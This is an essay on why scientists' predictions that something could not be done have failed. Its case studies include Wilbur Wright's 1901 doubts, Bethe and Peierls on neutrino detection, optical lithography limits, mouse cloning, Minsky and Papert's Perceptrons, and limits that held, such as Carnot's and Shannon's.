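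Wilbur Wright briefly gave up again in August 1901. That summer's glider had 22-foot wings and produced only about a third of the lift he and Orville had calculated. Octave Chanute, the engineer who knew most about earlier attempts, told them their results were better than anyone else had achieved, but Wilbur thought the experiments had failed. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his prediction that men would sometime fly, but that it would "not be within our lifetime".

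The number of years is uncertain. In a speech in Paris in 1908, quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur remembered telling Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. Orville remembered "a thousand". All three versions are later recollections, and a remark to a brother after a bad summer is hardly a considered forecast. Still, nobody had better information about gliders than Wilbur, and even the mildest version was too pessimistic, since the brothers made powered flights in December 1903.

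He had calculated the lift from published tables of air pressure, so the shortfall could mean either that flight was harder than he had thought or that the tables were wrong. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, two years of experiments with machines based on such tables convinced the brothers that the tables were too inaccurate to be useful for designing an aeroplane. They built a small wind tunnel in 1901 to make their own measurements and tested more than a hundred surfaces that winter. In his prediction, he had mistaken a bad measurement for a property of the air. The brothers could correct the error cheaply because they built their own equipment and kept testing after he made the prediction.

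### Neutrinos, from 1934 to 1956

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron, and physicists in the 1920s found that the electrons carried away less energy than the nuclei lost. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen neutral particle took the rest. In 1934 Enrico Fermi turned the idea into a theory of the particle, which he named the neutrino. The same year, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used his theory to ask whether anyone could detect one.

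Bilenky (2012), in *Neutrino. History of a unique particle*, goes through their argument. A neutrino can reveal itself by causing beta decay in reverse, in which a nucleus absorbs it and emits an electron or a positron, the electron's positively charged twin. The same nuclear properties govern both processes, so a nucleus that is slow to emit neutrinos is also unlikely to absorb them. Let $\sigma$ be the cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutrino, and $T$ the half-life of the decay. Then

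$$\sigma = \frac{A}{T},$$

where $A$ has the dimensions of an area multiplied by a time. Bethe and Peierls did not calculate $A$ exactly. They took the longest length and the longest time that could plausibly be involved, both of them set by the mass of the electron, and obtained

$$\sigma < \left(\frac{\hbar}{m_e c}\right)^2 \frac{\hbar}{m_e c^2}\,\frac{1}{T}.$$

Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls based their estimate of the neutrino's cross-section on a length of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ centimetres and a time of about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. For a half-life of three minutes, this gives a cross-section below 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. A neutrino would on average cross more than 10¹⁴ kilometres of solid matter, over ten light years, before being absorbed. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

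The physics was good. The cross-section turned out to be several times larger than their ceiling, which is a small error for so rough a method and far too small to have rescued an experiment in 1934. But they had calculated what happens to one neutrino. An experimenter needs to know how many captures to expect, and that is

$$\text{captures per second} = \Phi N \sigma,$$

where $\Phi$ is the number of neutrinos crossing each square centimetre per second and $N$ is the number of target nuclei. Only $\sigma$ is fixed by nature.

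A gram of radium, a large amount in 1934, undergoes about 37 billion decays a second. A source emitting that many neutrinos sends roughly 300,000 a second through each square centimetre a metre away. An early neutrino detector, built in 1953, had a target of about 10²⁸ protons in some 300 litres of liquid, according to *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics*. With a cross-section of 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres, it would have captured one neutrino from such a source every 180 years. *Eighty Years of Neutrino Physics* (2008) puts the supply from a nuclear reactor at about 10¹³ neutrinos per square centimetre per second, which raises the rate to about 20 captures an hour.

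Bethe and Peierls could not have known about reactors, because fission was discovered more than four years later. Their result continued to discourage people after that discovery. Bilenky writes that the neutrino was generally considered undetectable, and that Bruno Pontecorvo was the first to challenge this opinion, in 1946. Pontecorvo suggested exposing a large volume of material to neutrinos, possibly from a reactor, and collecting the radioactive atoms produced by neutrino captures.

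In 1951 Frederick Reines, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, began planning to detect neutrinos from a nuclear explosion. He and Clyde Cowan designed an experiment that would place a detector of several tons in a shaft about 50 metres from a 20-kiloton bomb and would catch only a few neutrinos. The largest detectors of this type then held about a litre. Los Alamos Science's *Detecting the Poltergeist* (1997) quotes Reines on the laboratory's habit of choosing the most interesting goal "without initial concern as to feasibility".

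Reines and Cowan switched to a reactor once they had a better way to distinguish neutrinos from cosmic rays and other disturbances. Reactors emit antineutrinos, the antimatter version of neutrinos, which theory treats in nearly the same way. A proton that captures one turns into a neutron and emits a positron, which causes a flash almost at once. The neutron wanders until a cadmium nucleus absorbs it, causing a second flash. Counting only pairs of flashes removes most false signals. Their first attempt, in 1953, was inconclusive, but in 1956 they recorded 2.88 events an hour at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina. *Nobel Leptons* reports that the count varied with the reactor's power and matched the expected cross-section.

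Bethe recalled the prediction in a 1996 interview, *Fermi postulates the beta-decay theory*. He said that he and Peierls had been "quite right" about the only way to observe a neutrino and "fortunately quite wrong" that nobody ever would. They could have used the figures they already had to divide the rate an experiment needs by the rate they could get, and written instead that detection required a source tens of millions of times stronger than a gram of radium. That statement would have been true in 1934, and readers would have known to look again when the first reactor ran in 1942.

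### Hardy on the uses of number theory

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy made a prediction of this sort without any calculation. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) he wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that it was very unlikely anyone would for many years. Relativity had such a use within five years, since physicists used Einstein's relation between mass and energy to calculate how much energy fission releases.

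Number theory took longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a cipher based on prime numbers, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the same idea in 1977. Anyone can encrypt a message with a large public number, but reading it requires the two primes that multiply to make that number. Governments and armies came to rely on such ciphers. The ciphers need arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, which was impractical by hand, so the theorems Hardy loved became useful to soldiers only after engineers had built fast computers. Hardy said "for many years", and 33 years is a fair reading of that. The number theory half of his prediction held up much better than the half about relativity, although people usually quote the number theory half as the blunder.

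### Optical lithography and its changing limit

Each of these predictions failed once, and any one of them could have been an unlucky guess. Chip-making is more instructive because engineers recalculated the same limit for decades, and the technique kept exceeding it.

Chip-makers use optical lithography to print circuit patterns on silicon. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine called an aligner then shines light through a patterned template, the mask, and projects its image onto the resist. Developing the resist leaves a pattern that guides the next manufacturing step, and the maker may repeat the process twenty times on one chip. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the industry judges an aligner mainly by the smallest feature it can print, which in the late 1960s was 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

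The main study of the predictions is by Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, which became a journal article in 1995. Rebecca Henderson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986. The formula they all used was

$$\text{resolution} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}.$$

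Resolution here means the size of the smallest printable feature, so lower is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can bring to the wafer. The number $k_1$ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls its process.

In 1977, when experts first confidently predicted a limit, they assumed a numerical aperture of at most about 0.167 and a $k_1$ of about 1. Aligners of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre), so the smallest features would be about 2.6 micrometres. The experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 240 nanometres, which put the limit at 240 / 0.167 nanometres, or about 1.44 micrometres. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre wavelength the "i-line", but the i-line is at 365 nanometres.) They expected aligners using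 X-rays or electron beams to replace those using light before the end of the 1980s.

They had a reason for choosing 0.167. A larger lens prints finer detail but reduces the depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs. The formula is

$$\text{depth of focus} = k_2 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{(\text{numerical aperture})^2},$$

with $k_2$ equal to 0.5. Chip manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. If we set the second formula equal to three times the first, the wavelength cancels, and

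$$\text{numerical aperture} = \frac{k_2}{3k_1} = \frac{0.5}{3} \approx 0.167.$$

The 3 in this calculation was a customer requirement. As aligners approached their supposed limit, manufacturers worked harder to control focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 with a 1 raises the permitted aperture to 0.5.

Two other assumptions proved wrong at about the same time. The dominant aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirror systems, which are hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. A rival design with glass lenses arrived in 1978. In the early 1980s Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience of optics, entered the industry and made lenses that the established firms had not thought possible. Better resists and process control also reduced $k_1$ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.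 The table shows how far the calculated limit moved as a result.

| Assumptions | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | $k_1$ | Calculated limit (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligners in use in 1977 | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| The 1977 limit | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Relaxed focus requirement | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Large lens, laboratory process | 240 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

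Industry experts then based new predictions on the new figures. When Henderson was writing, they put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres. She calculated that, at the pace of the time, optical lithography would therefore be replaced at the leading edge within three or four years, but that prediction failed too. In a trade magazine, Griff Resor described a later industry plan in which optical lithography would end before features reached 0.10 micrometres, and said the plan "didn't last long". An insider quoted in SPIE's *Microlithography* thought the newest type of optical machine might eventually reach 0.13 micrometres, which was also too cautious. Hogan (2002), in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, reported conventional wisdom that fundamental changes were looming.

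Two worked examples show how far the method went. An early machine with glass lenses, using the old 436-nanometre light, had an aperture of 0.28. With $k_1$ at 0.8,

$$0.8 \times \frac{436}{0.28} \approx 1{,}250 \text{ nanometres}.$$

This is already below the 1977 limit of 1,440 nanometres, without any change in the light. The most advanced machines of the following generations used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. With $k_1$ at 0.3,

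$$0.3 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 43 \text{ nanometres}.$$

Features shrank by a factor of 29 between the two. The larger aperture accounts for a factor of 4.8, the lower $k_1$ for 2.7 and the shorter wavelength for 2.3. Shorter wavelengths contributed the least, although the experts of 1977 had seen them as the only practical way forward.

### Why the insiders kept getting it wrong

Henderson blames the way experience accumulates in a mature industry. Engineers who spend years improving one design stop noticing the conditions it depends on. They assumed that $k_1$ was about 1 because it had been about 1 in every factory they had worked with. It looked like a physical constant, but it summarized a great deal of practice that nobody had examined closely. The fitted constants in the scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's error to the computation used to train it, might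 similarly depend on current practice.

The industry's experts were also forecasting progress in several fields but knew only one of them thoroughly. An aligner engineer could judge the next aligner, but the limit depended on lens makers in Japan, resist chemists, and customers who could decide to accept a tighter focus.

They overrated the alternatives for a related reason. Fabian Pease recalls that electron beams drew lines narrower than 100 nanometres in 1960 and 10 nanometres wide in 1963, so their resolution was not in doubt. But fine electron beams exposed wafers too slowly for a factory. X-ray aligners needed very powerful and expensive sources, and their masks had to be as small as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. The first X-ray aligners were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but when Henderson was writing they had to reach about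 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on them. SemiWiki attributes the failure mostly to the "false assumption" that optical methods could not make features smaller than 0.25 micrometres.

Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced light on schedule, nobody would have gone on improving optical aligners, and the 1977 limit would look like a successful prediction. This makes it harder to count how often such predictions are right, since some may have succeeded only because people believed them and stopped trying. Her own study cannot be used to estimate the frequency either, because she chose optical lithography for having lasted unexpectedly long. An industry whose technique became obsolete when predicted would have attracted less interest.

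### The limits that did bind

Optical lithography with ordinary lenses did eventually reach limits, some of them physical. A lens's numerical aperture is the sine of the widest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. A sine cannot exceed 1, and air has an index of about 1, so no lens working in air can have an aperture above 1. Engineers got past this limit by putting a film of water under the lens. Water has an index of 1.44 at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and practical lenses reached an aperture of 1.35 but went no higher. Companies looked for liquids and lens materials with higher indices to increase the aperture further, but gave up.

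For evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, $k_1$ cannot fall below 0.25. A pattern of lines on the mask splits the light into separate beams, and the finer the pattern, the wider the angle between them. The lens has to collect at least two of the beams to form an image. The angle between two collected beams is widest when they enter at opposite edges of the lens, so the smallest possible spacing from one line to the next is the wavelength divided by twice the aperture. A line takes up half that spacing, so the narrowest line is 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the aperture. For a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, this is 36 nanometres, not far below what factories achieved.

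Chipmakers stopped moving to shorter wavelengths for practical reasons. They spent years trying to use 157-nanometre light, which ordinary lens glass absorbs. They abandoned it in the early 2000s because suitable crystal lenses were difficult to make and water immersion was cheaper.

Manufacturers then printed finer patterns by exposing or etching the same layer several times, with each pass filling in lines between the earlier ones. This let optical methods serve the 14-nanometre generation, an industry label that no longer corresponds to the width of a printed line. No law of optics limits the number of passes, but each one adds cost and has to line up with the others, and these problems eventually made another light source worthwhile. From 2019, leading manufacturers used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers of their most advanced chips.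 Early developers of this technique had called it soft X-ray lithography, so the prediction that X-rays would take over came partly true, about thirty years late. The 193-nanometre machines still print many of the other layers.

The physics behind the two hard limits was already well known in 1977. An expert who considered only the laws of optics, and kept the 240-nanometre light, would have used an aperture of 1 and a $k_1$ of 0.25 and calculated a limit of 60 nanometres. The published limit was 24 times larger entirely because of assumptions about lenses, resists and customers.

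## Treating failed attempts as proof: mammal cloning and early neural networks

The engineers who misjudged the limits of lithography based their predictions on a formula. Other researchers have concluded that something cannot be done because capable people tried and failed. Failed attempts are evidence, and sometimes the only evidence available, but they bear directly only on the method people tried. Researchers often draw much broader conclusions from them.

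### Moving nuclei between mouse eggs

Every cell in an animal descends from one fertilised egg. For much of the twentieth century, biologists did not know whether a cell that turned into skin or nerve permanently lost the use of its other genes. One way to find out is nuclear transfer, in which the experimenter replaces an egg's nucleus with one from an older cell and waits to see whether an animal develops. If one does, it is a clone of the animal that supplied the nucleus.

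Frog experiments left it unclear whether adult cells could be used to clone an animal. As Rossant recounts in *The Science of Animal Cloning*, John Gurdon grew a few adult frogs from the gut cells of tadpoles in 1962, and by 1975 about 4% of nuclei from adult skin cells produced tadpoles, but none of those tadpoles became adult frogs. Adult cells might have permanently lost something needed for development, or the transfer might have damaged the chromosomes, because a nucleus from a slowly dividing cell had about an hour to prepare for the rapid divisions of a frog embryo. Careful analysis at the time suggested that chromosome damage was the more likely cause.

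James McGrath and Davor Solter, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, took up the question in mice. Earlier researchers had pierced the egg's membrane with a pipette, and many eggs fell apart. McGrath and Solter instead drew the nucleus out inside a small bubble of membrane, then used an inactivated virus to fuse the bubble with another egg. *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo* (McGrath and Solter, 1986) describes how they checked that this did no harm by swapping nuclei between newly fertilised eggs from mice with different coat colours. From 69 transfers they got ten pups with the donor's colour, about one in seven, the same rate as for their control embryos.

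They then put nuclei from different stages of development into emptied fertilised eggs. With nuclei from other newly fertilised eggs, 95% of the embryos grew in the dish to the morula or blastocyst stage, a ball of up to about a hundred cells. The figure fell to 19% with nuclei from two-cell embryos, and to zero with nuclei from eight-cell embryos or the inner cells of a blastocyst. According to Kind and Schnieke's *Cloning Mammals*, the 1984 paper in *Science* concluded that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible".

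Kind and Schnieke, who later helped to clone Dolly the sheep, think it was reasonable to interpret the results as a rapid loss of the ability to form a whole animal. The coat-colour test had ruled out clumsy handling, but not the possibility that emptying the egg removed something that an older nucleus needs and a fresh one doesn't. But Rossant points out that mouse cells from as late as the early blastocyst could still develop fully when experimenters combined them with other embryonic cells, so their genes had to be intact. The nuclei must have failed for some other reason.

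The word "simple" limited the claim to a technique, much as Rutherford's "means at present at our disposal" had done, but "biologically" made it a claim about nature again. The experiments supported only the narrower claim that nobody could clone a mouse by putting an older nucleus into an emptied fertilised egg in this way.

### From the wrong egg to Dolly

When McGrath and Solter's paper appeared, three cloned lambs were already a few months old. Steen Willadsen, a Danish veterinarian, had made them by fusing single cells from eight-cell sheep embryos with emptied, unfertilised eggs. McGrath and Solter had used fertilised eggs because unfertilised mouse eggs were too fragile to survive the operation. Willadsen did not publish his results until 1986.

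The type of egg mattered because an egg contains substances that can reset a nucleus to its embryonic state. After fertilisation, the egg's nuclei probably absorb these substances, so removing the nuclei removes the substances too. An unfertilised egg has paused partway through a division and has no membrane around its chromosomes, so the substances stay in the rest of the cell when the chromosomes are removed. There is also less time for resetting in mice. Rossant notes that a mouse embryo starts to use its own genes at the two-cell stage, while a sheep embryo does so only at eight to sixteen cells.

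Researchers then concluded from the same failures that cloning would always need unfertilised eggs. *Developmental reprogramming after chromosome transfer into mitotic mouse zygotes* (2007) overturned this too. Fertilised mouse eggs worked if the experimenter waited until they were dividing and the nuclear membrane had broken down.

By 1986, McGrath and Solter had begun to doubt their own test. They suspected they had inserted the older nuclei too late, after some short-lived signal had gone, so they tried again with eggs activated less than three hours earlier. Of 198 eggs that received nuclei from embryos of eight to sixteen cells, 112 never divided and 61 divided once. One reached the morula stage and one became a blastocyst, but McGrath and Solter had not confirmed that the donor nuclei were responsible. They were also unsure what Willadsen's lambs proved, because a single cell from an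 eight-cell sheep embryo can sometimes grow into a lamb without nuclear transfer.

Philippidis writes in *“Eureka Moment” Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago* that Ian Wilmut, who worked on livestock embryos in Scotland, was in a Dublin bar in 1987 when he heard about Willadsen's further successes with cattle. Wilmut changed the direction of his research and recruited Keith Campbell, who studied how cells divide, to the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh.

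Campbell and Wilmut dealt with a timing problem. An electrical pulse fuses the donor cell with the egg and starts development, and the new embryo then copies all its DNA. If the donor cell has already copied its DNA to prepare for dividing, the embryo copies it again and ends up with too many chromosomes or broken ones. The Roslin team avoided this by cutting the serum in the donor cells' culture from 10% to 0.5% for five days, which starved the cells and stopped them before they copied their DNA.

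In 1995 this produced two lambs from cultured embryo cells. Kind and Schnieke then suggested trying adult cells, but were told it was too soon. The team tried anyway, as *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) reports. They fused cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe with 277 emptied eggs, let the embryos grow inside sheep for six days, and recovered 247. The team put the 29 that had reached the morula or blastocyst stage into 13 ewes, and one gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996.

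The team that cloned Dolly thought a donor cell's nucleus was easier to reset when the cell was dormant. Biologists later dropped that idea, but Wilmut, Bai and Taylor (2015), in *Somatic cell nuclear transfer*, still hold that success depends on coordinating the cell cycles of donor and egg. So the team was partly wrong about why its method had worked. Some prominent scientists thought Dolly was a fraud or a fluke until July 1998, when DNA tests confirmed her origin and a group in Hawaii reported a mouse cloned from an adult cell.

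Solter had changed his mind earlier. Wilmut and colleagues cite his 1996 article for the speculation that many kinds of dormant cell would work. In his later review, *Mammalian cloning* (Solter, 2000), he still described cloning from adult cells, accurately, as "a hit-and-miss procedure".

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest success rate that is still compatible with the failures, statisticians usually ask which $p$ would make such a run only 5% likely:

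$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after $n$ failures and no successes is about $3/n$. A hundred failures, for example, still allow a rate of up to about 3%.

Dolly was one success in 277 attempts. Ruling out a success rate that low takes about 830 failures in a row, three times 277. McGrath and Solter's 1986 account gives percentages but not counts for the 1984 transfers, so we can use the 198 transfers of the later series as a guide. If they had placed all 198 eggs in foster mothers and got no pups, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 1.5%, about four times Dolly's rate. A method with Dolly's success rate would fail 198 times in a row almost half the time.

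McGrath and Solter judged their embryos in a dish, where success is much more common than a live birth. By that measure, the Dolly experiment succeeded in 29 of 247 cases, or 12%, and only about 25 straight failures are needed to exclude a rate of 12%. McGrath and Solter's later series succeeded in two of 198. Their method in mice did work less well than the Roslin method in sheep, and another thousand transfers would probably have confirmed it, so small numbers were not the main problem.

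The rule applies only while the success rate stays the same, which in practice means while the method stays the same. Ten thousand failures with emptied fertilised eggs would have put an upper bound of 0.03% on that technique's success rate, but no bound on the success rate of Willadsen's. Robl, Gilligan and colleagues (1986), in *Nuclear transplantation in mouse embryos*, repeated the experiment independently and found that nuclei from eight-cell embryos supported only one or two divisions in emptied fertilised eggs. This strengthened the original observation but did not extend it to other eggs. In 1993 another group produced live mice from eight-cell nuclei by using unfertilised eggs.

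Every transfer into a fertilised egg will fail if cloning mammals is impossible, but also if it is possible and requires a different kind of egg. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the failures don't favour either hypothesis. The same is true when a language model fails a task under one style of prompt. To reach a conclusion about all methods, a researcher needs failures from methods that differ in the ways that might matter, or an argument that no method could work.

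### Theorems and a guess in *Perceptrons*

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had such an argument for one kind of machine. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed the perceptron, a type of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1957. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting numbers called weights. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's learning rule changes the weights after each mistake, and it always finds weights that work if any exist.

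Sometimes none exist. Suppose a perceptron should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, a task called exclusive-or. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. The four cases require

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition.

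The book proved much more general results. Its perceptrons receive an image through a set of fixed detectors, and learning changes only the weights on the detectors' outputs. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine cannot determine whether an image has an odd number of black points unless at least one detector takes input from every point. They also showed that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of points, the machine cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough. These theorems still hold, and better training cannot overcome the limits because no weights exist that would make the machine succeed.

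Adding another layer lets a network compute exclusive-or. One middle unit comes on if either input is on, a second comes on only if both are, and the output unit comes on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody in their circle had a good way to train the middle units. Rosenblatt's rule provides no way to determine which middle unit caused a wrong answer, and because each unit jumps from 0 to 1, a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the output. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer in the early 1960s and had given up.

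Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. They labeled the guess fairly, but readers could easily give it the same authority as the proofs that filled the book.

The prediction was wrong, and some of the evidence against it already existed. In 1967, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan had described how to train several layers by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. His student Saito had used the method on a five-layer network with two trainable layers to separate patterns that a single-layer perceptron cannot. Others worked out an efficient way to do the calculation during the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known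 in 1986 as backpropagation.

Backpropagation replaces the sudden jump with a smooth curve $s$, so that a small change to any weight makes a small change to the output. Suppose the network outputs $y$ when the right answer is $t$, and measure the error as $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. For the weight $w_{ij}$ that links input $x_j$ to middle unit $i$, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}} = (y-t)\,s'(b)\,v_i\,s'(a_i)\,x_j,$$

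where $a_i$ is the total reaching the middle unit, $b$ the total reaching the output unit and $v_i$ the weight between the two. This settles how much of the blame each middle unit deserves. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used it to train small networks on exclusive-or and on the odd-or-even problem. Developers still use backpropagation to train language models, which have many layers.

In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert objected that the new successes were on small problems and might not carry over to large ones. They added that backpropagation lacked the guarantee that Rosenblatt's rule had, since it can settle on weights that are not the best available. They were right about the guarantee but wrong to expect little in practice from a method without one.

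How much the book slowed research is still in dispute. It probably discouraged some American funders, and the popular account is that it persuaded them to abandon neural networks for more than a decade. But Minsky and Papert maintained in 1988 that progress had already nearly stopped by 1969 for lack of theory, and Widrow's experience fits that. Computers were also slow, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Work still continued in the 1970s, much of it outside the United States. Minsky and Papert's results had circulated for several years before publication, so comparing the field before and after 1969 does not isolate the book's effect. The book seems to have been one of several causes of the slowdown, but the evidence is too thin to say how large its effect was.

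If the book did drive people away, its prediction went largely untested, as the 1977 lithography limit would have if X-rays had taken over on schedule. By the early 1980s, more than a decade had passed with no widely known success at training many layers, but this was weak evidence of a limit because $n$ in the rule of three is the number of attempts, and few people had been trying.

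## How often scientists' predictions about their own fields are wrong

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", Newcomb's doubts about flying machines and the claim that mice could not be cloned are well known because the predictions failed. We can learn from them how such predictions go wrong, but not how often. Suppose researchers in one field make 1,000 predictions about limits, researchers in another make 100, and 50 fail in each field. The failure rates are 5% and 50%, but a list of failures would have 50 entries for either field. To estimate a failure rate, we also need to count the predictions that came true, which few people record.

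### What collectors leave out

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, sorts dated statements about AI into those that proved false and those still open, with no category for those that came true. Nearly everyone it quotes expected too much of AI, whereas Clarke mostly quoted people who expected too little of technology. Because each collector looked for one kind of mistake, someone who read only one collection would get a one-sided impression of how experts err.

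Some of the most popular examples also have no source. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that everything that can be invented has been invented. Nobody has found this in his papers, and his report for that year urged the country to rely on invention. The British magazine Punch printed a similar line as a joke at about the same time.

Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but there is no record of this. The most likely origin is a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son said that IBM had expected a sales tour for a new machine to bring in five orders, but it brought in 18.

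The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly announced in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover. What he did that year was give a lecture on two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light, problems that physicists later solved with relativity and quantum theory. (He isn't entirely innocent. In 1896 he wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any flying machine except the balloon.)

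### Limits that held

Some predicted limits have survived long and expensive attempts to get around them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine could get from heat. The steam engines of his day turned at most a few per cent of the heat in their coal into work. He looked for an argument that would cover any engine, whatever it was made of, rather than treating the best existing engines as the limit.

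In modern terms, the argument starts with an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Running forwards, it takes heat $Q$ from something hot, turns a share $\eta$ of it into work, and releases the rest into something cold. Running backwards, it uses work $\eta Q$ to put heat $Q$ back into the hot object. Now suppose somebody builds a better engine, with a share $\eta'$ larger than $\eta$. It could drive the ideal engine backwards and still have work $(\eta' - \eta)Q$ left over. The hot object would be back where it started, so all that work would have come from cooling the cold one. A ship could then cross the ocean without fuel by chilling seawater. No one has ever seen heat behave like this, so no engine can beat the ideal one. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (the later Lord Kelvin) put the argument on a sound footing around 1850, and it gives a maximum of

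$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and a surrounding temperature of 25°C, this is 1 − 298/873, or 66%. The best steam power stations reach a little under 50%.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a similar limit for communication in 1948. If a channel carries a band of frequencies $B$ wide, with signal power $S$ and noise power $N$, the most information it can carry with as few errors as we like is

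$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second. An ordinary telephone line carried about 3,100 hertz, and a good one had a signal some 3,000 times stronger than the noise, which gives about 36,000 bits per second. Modems for such lines started at a few hundred bits per second in the early 1960s and stopped at 33,600 in 1996. The later 56,000-bit modems needed a digital connection at one end, which removed a source of noise, so they were using a better channel.

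Many engineers believed that no practical code could exceed the cutoff rate, a speed below Shannon's limit, because decoding would become unmanageable. That belief rested on the decoding methods known at the time. In 1993 a French team presented turbo codes, which exceeded the cutoff rate and needed less than 20% more signal power than the minimum Shannon had proved.

The equipment's properties are variables in both Carnot's and Shannon's formulas. Carnot's limit on efficiency rises if engineers can make hotter steam, and Shannon's limit on data rate rises with a wider band. The lithography experts of 1977 also used a formula, but they calculated their limit using the equipment figures of the time. However, Carnot's and Shannon's limits were chosen as examples because they held, so they don't show how often such predictions are right.

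### Insiders who expected too much

Nuclear fusion is the standard example of optimism. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy under control. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons from ZETA, a British machine, came from fusion at very high temperature. Within months his colleagues showed that they came from something else. Cockcroft's estimate gets a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

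In 1976, American officials made a more careful forecast, with five plans at different budgets. The most expensive would have produced a demonstration power station by about 1990, while the cheapest would never have produced one. Actual spending soon fell below the cheapest plan, so the delay in fusion power is weak evidence about the officials' technical judgment. In December 2022, an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The 2024 schedule for ITER, the largest fusion experiment under construction, puts its first runs with full fusion fuel in 2039.

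Several founders of AI research underestimated how long their goals would take. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 Life magazine article quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. No machine met any of these deadlines. AI systems now do much of the mental work Simon had in mind, which suggests that he was wrong mainly about the timing.

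Minsky made the opposite mistake at the same time. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he guessed that many-layered networks would prove sterile. He expected too much from the methods he worked on and too little from a rival one. Correcting for a researcher's bias therefore requires knowing whether a prediction is about their own method or a rival's.

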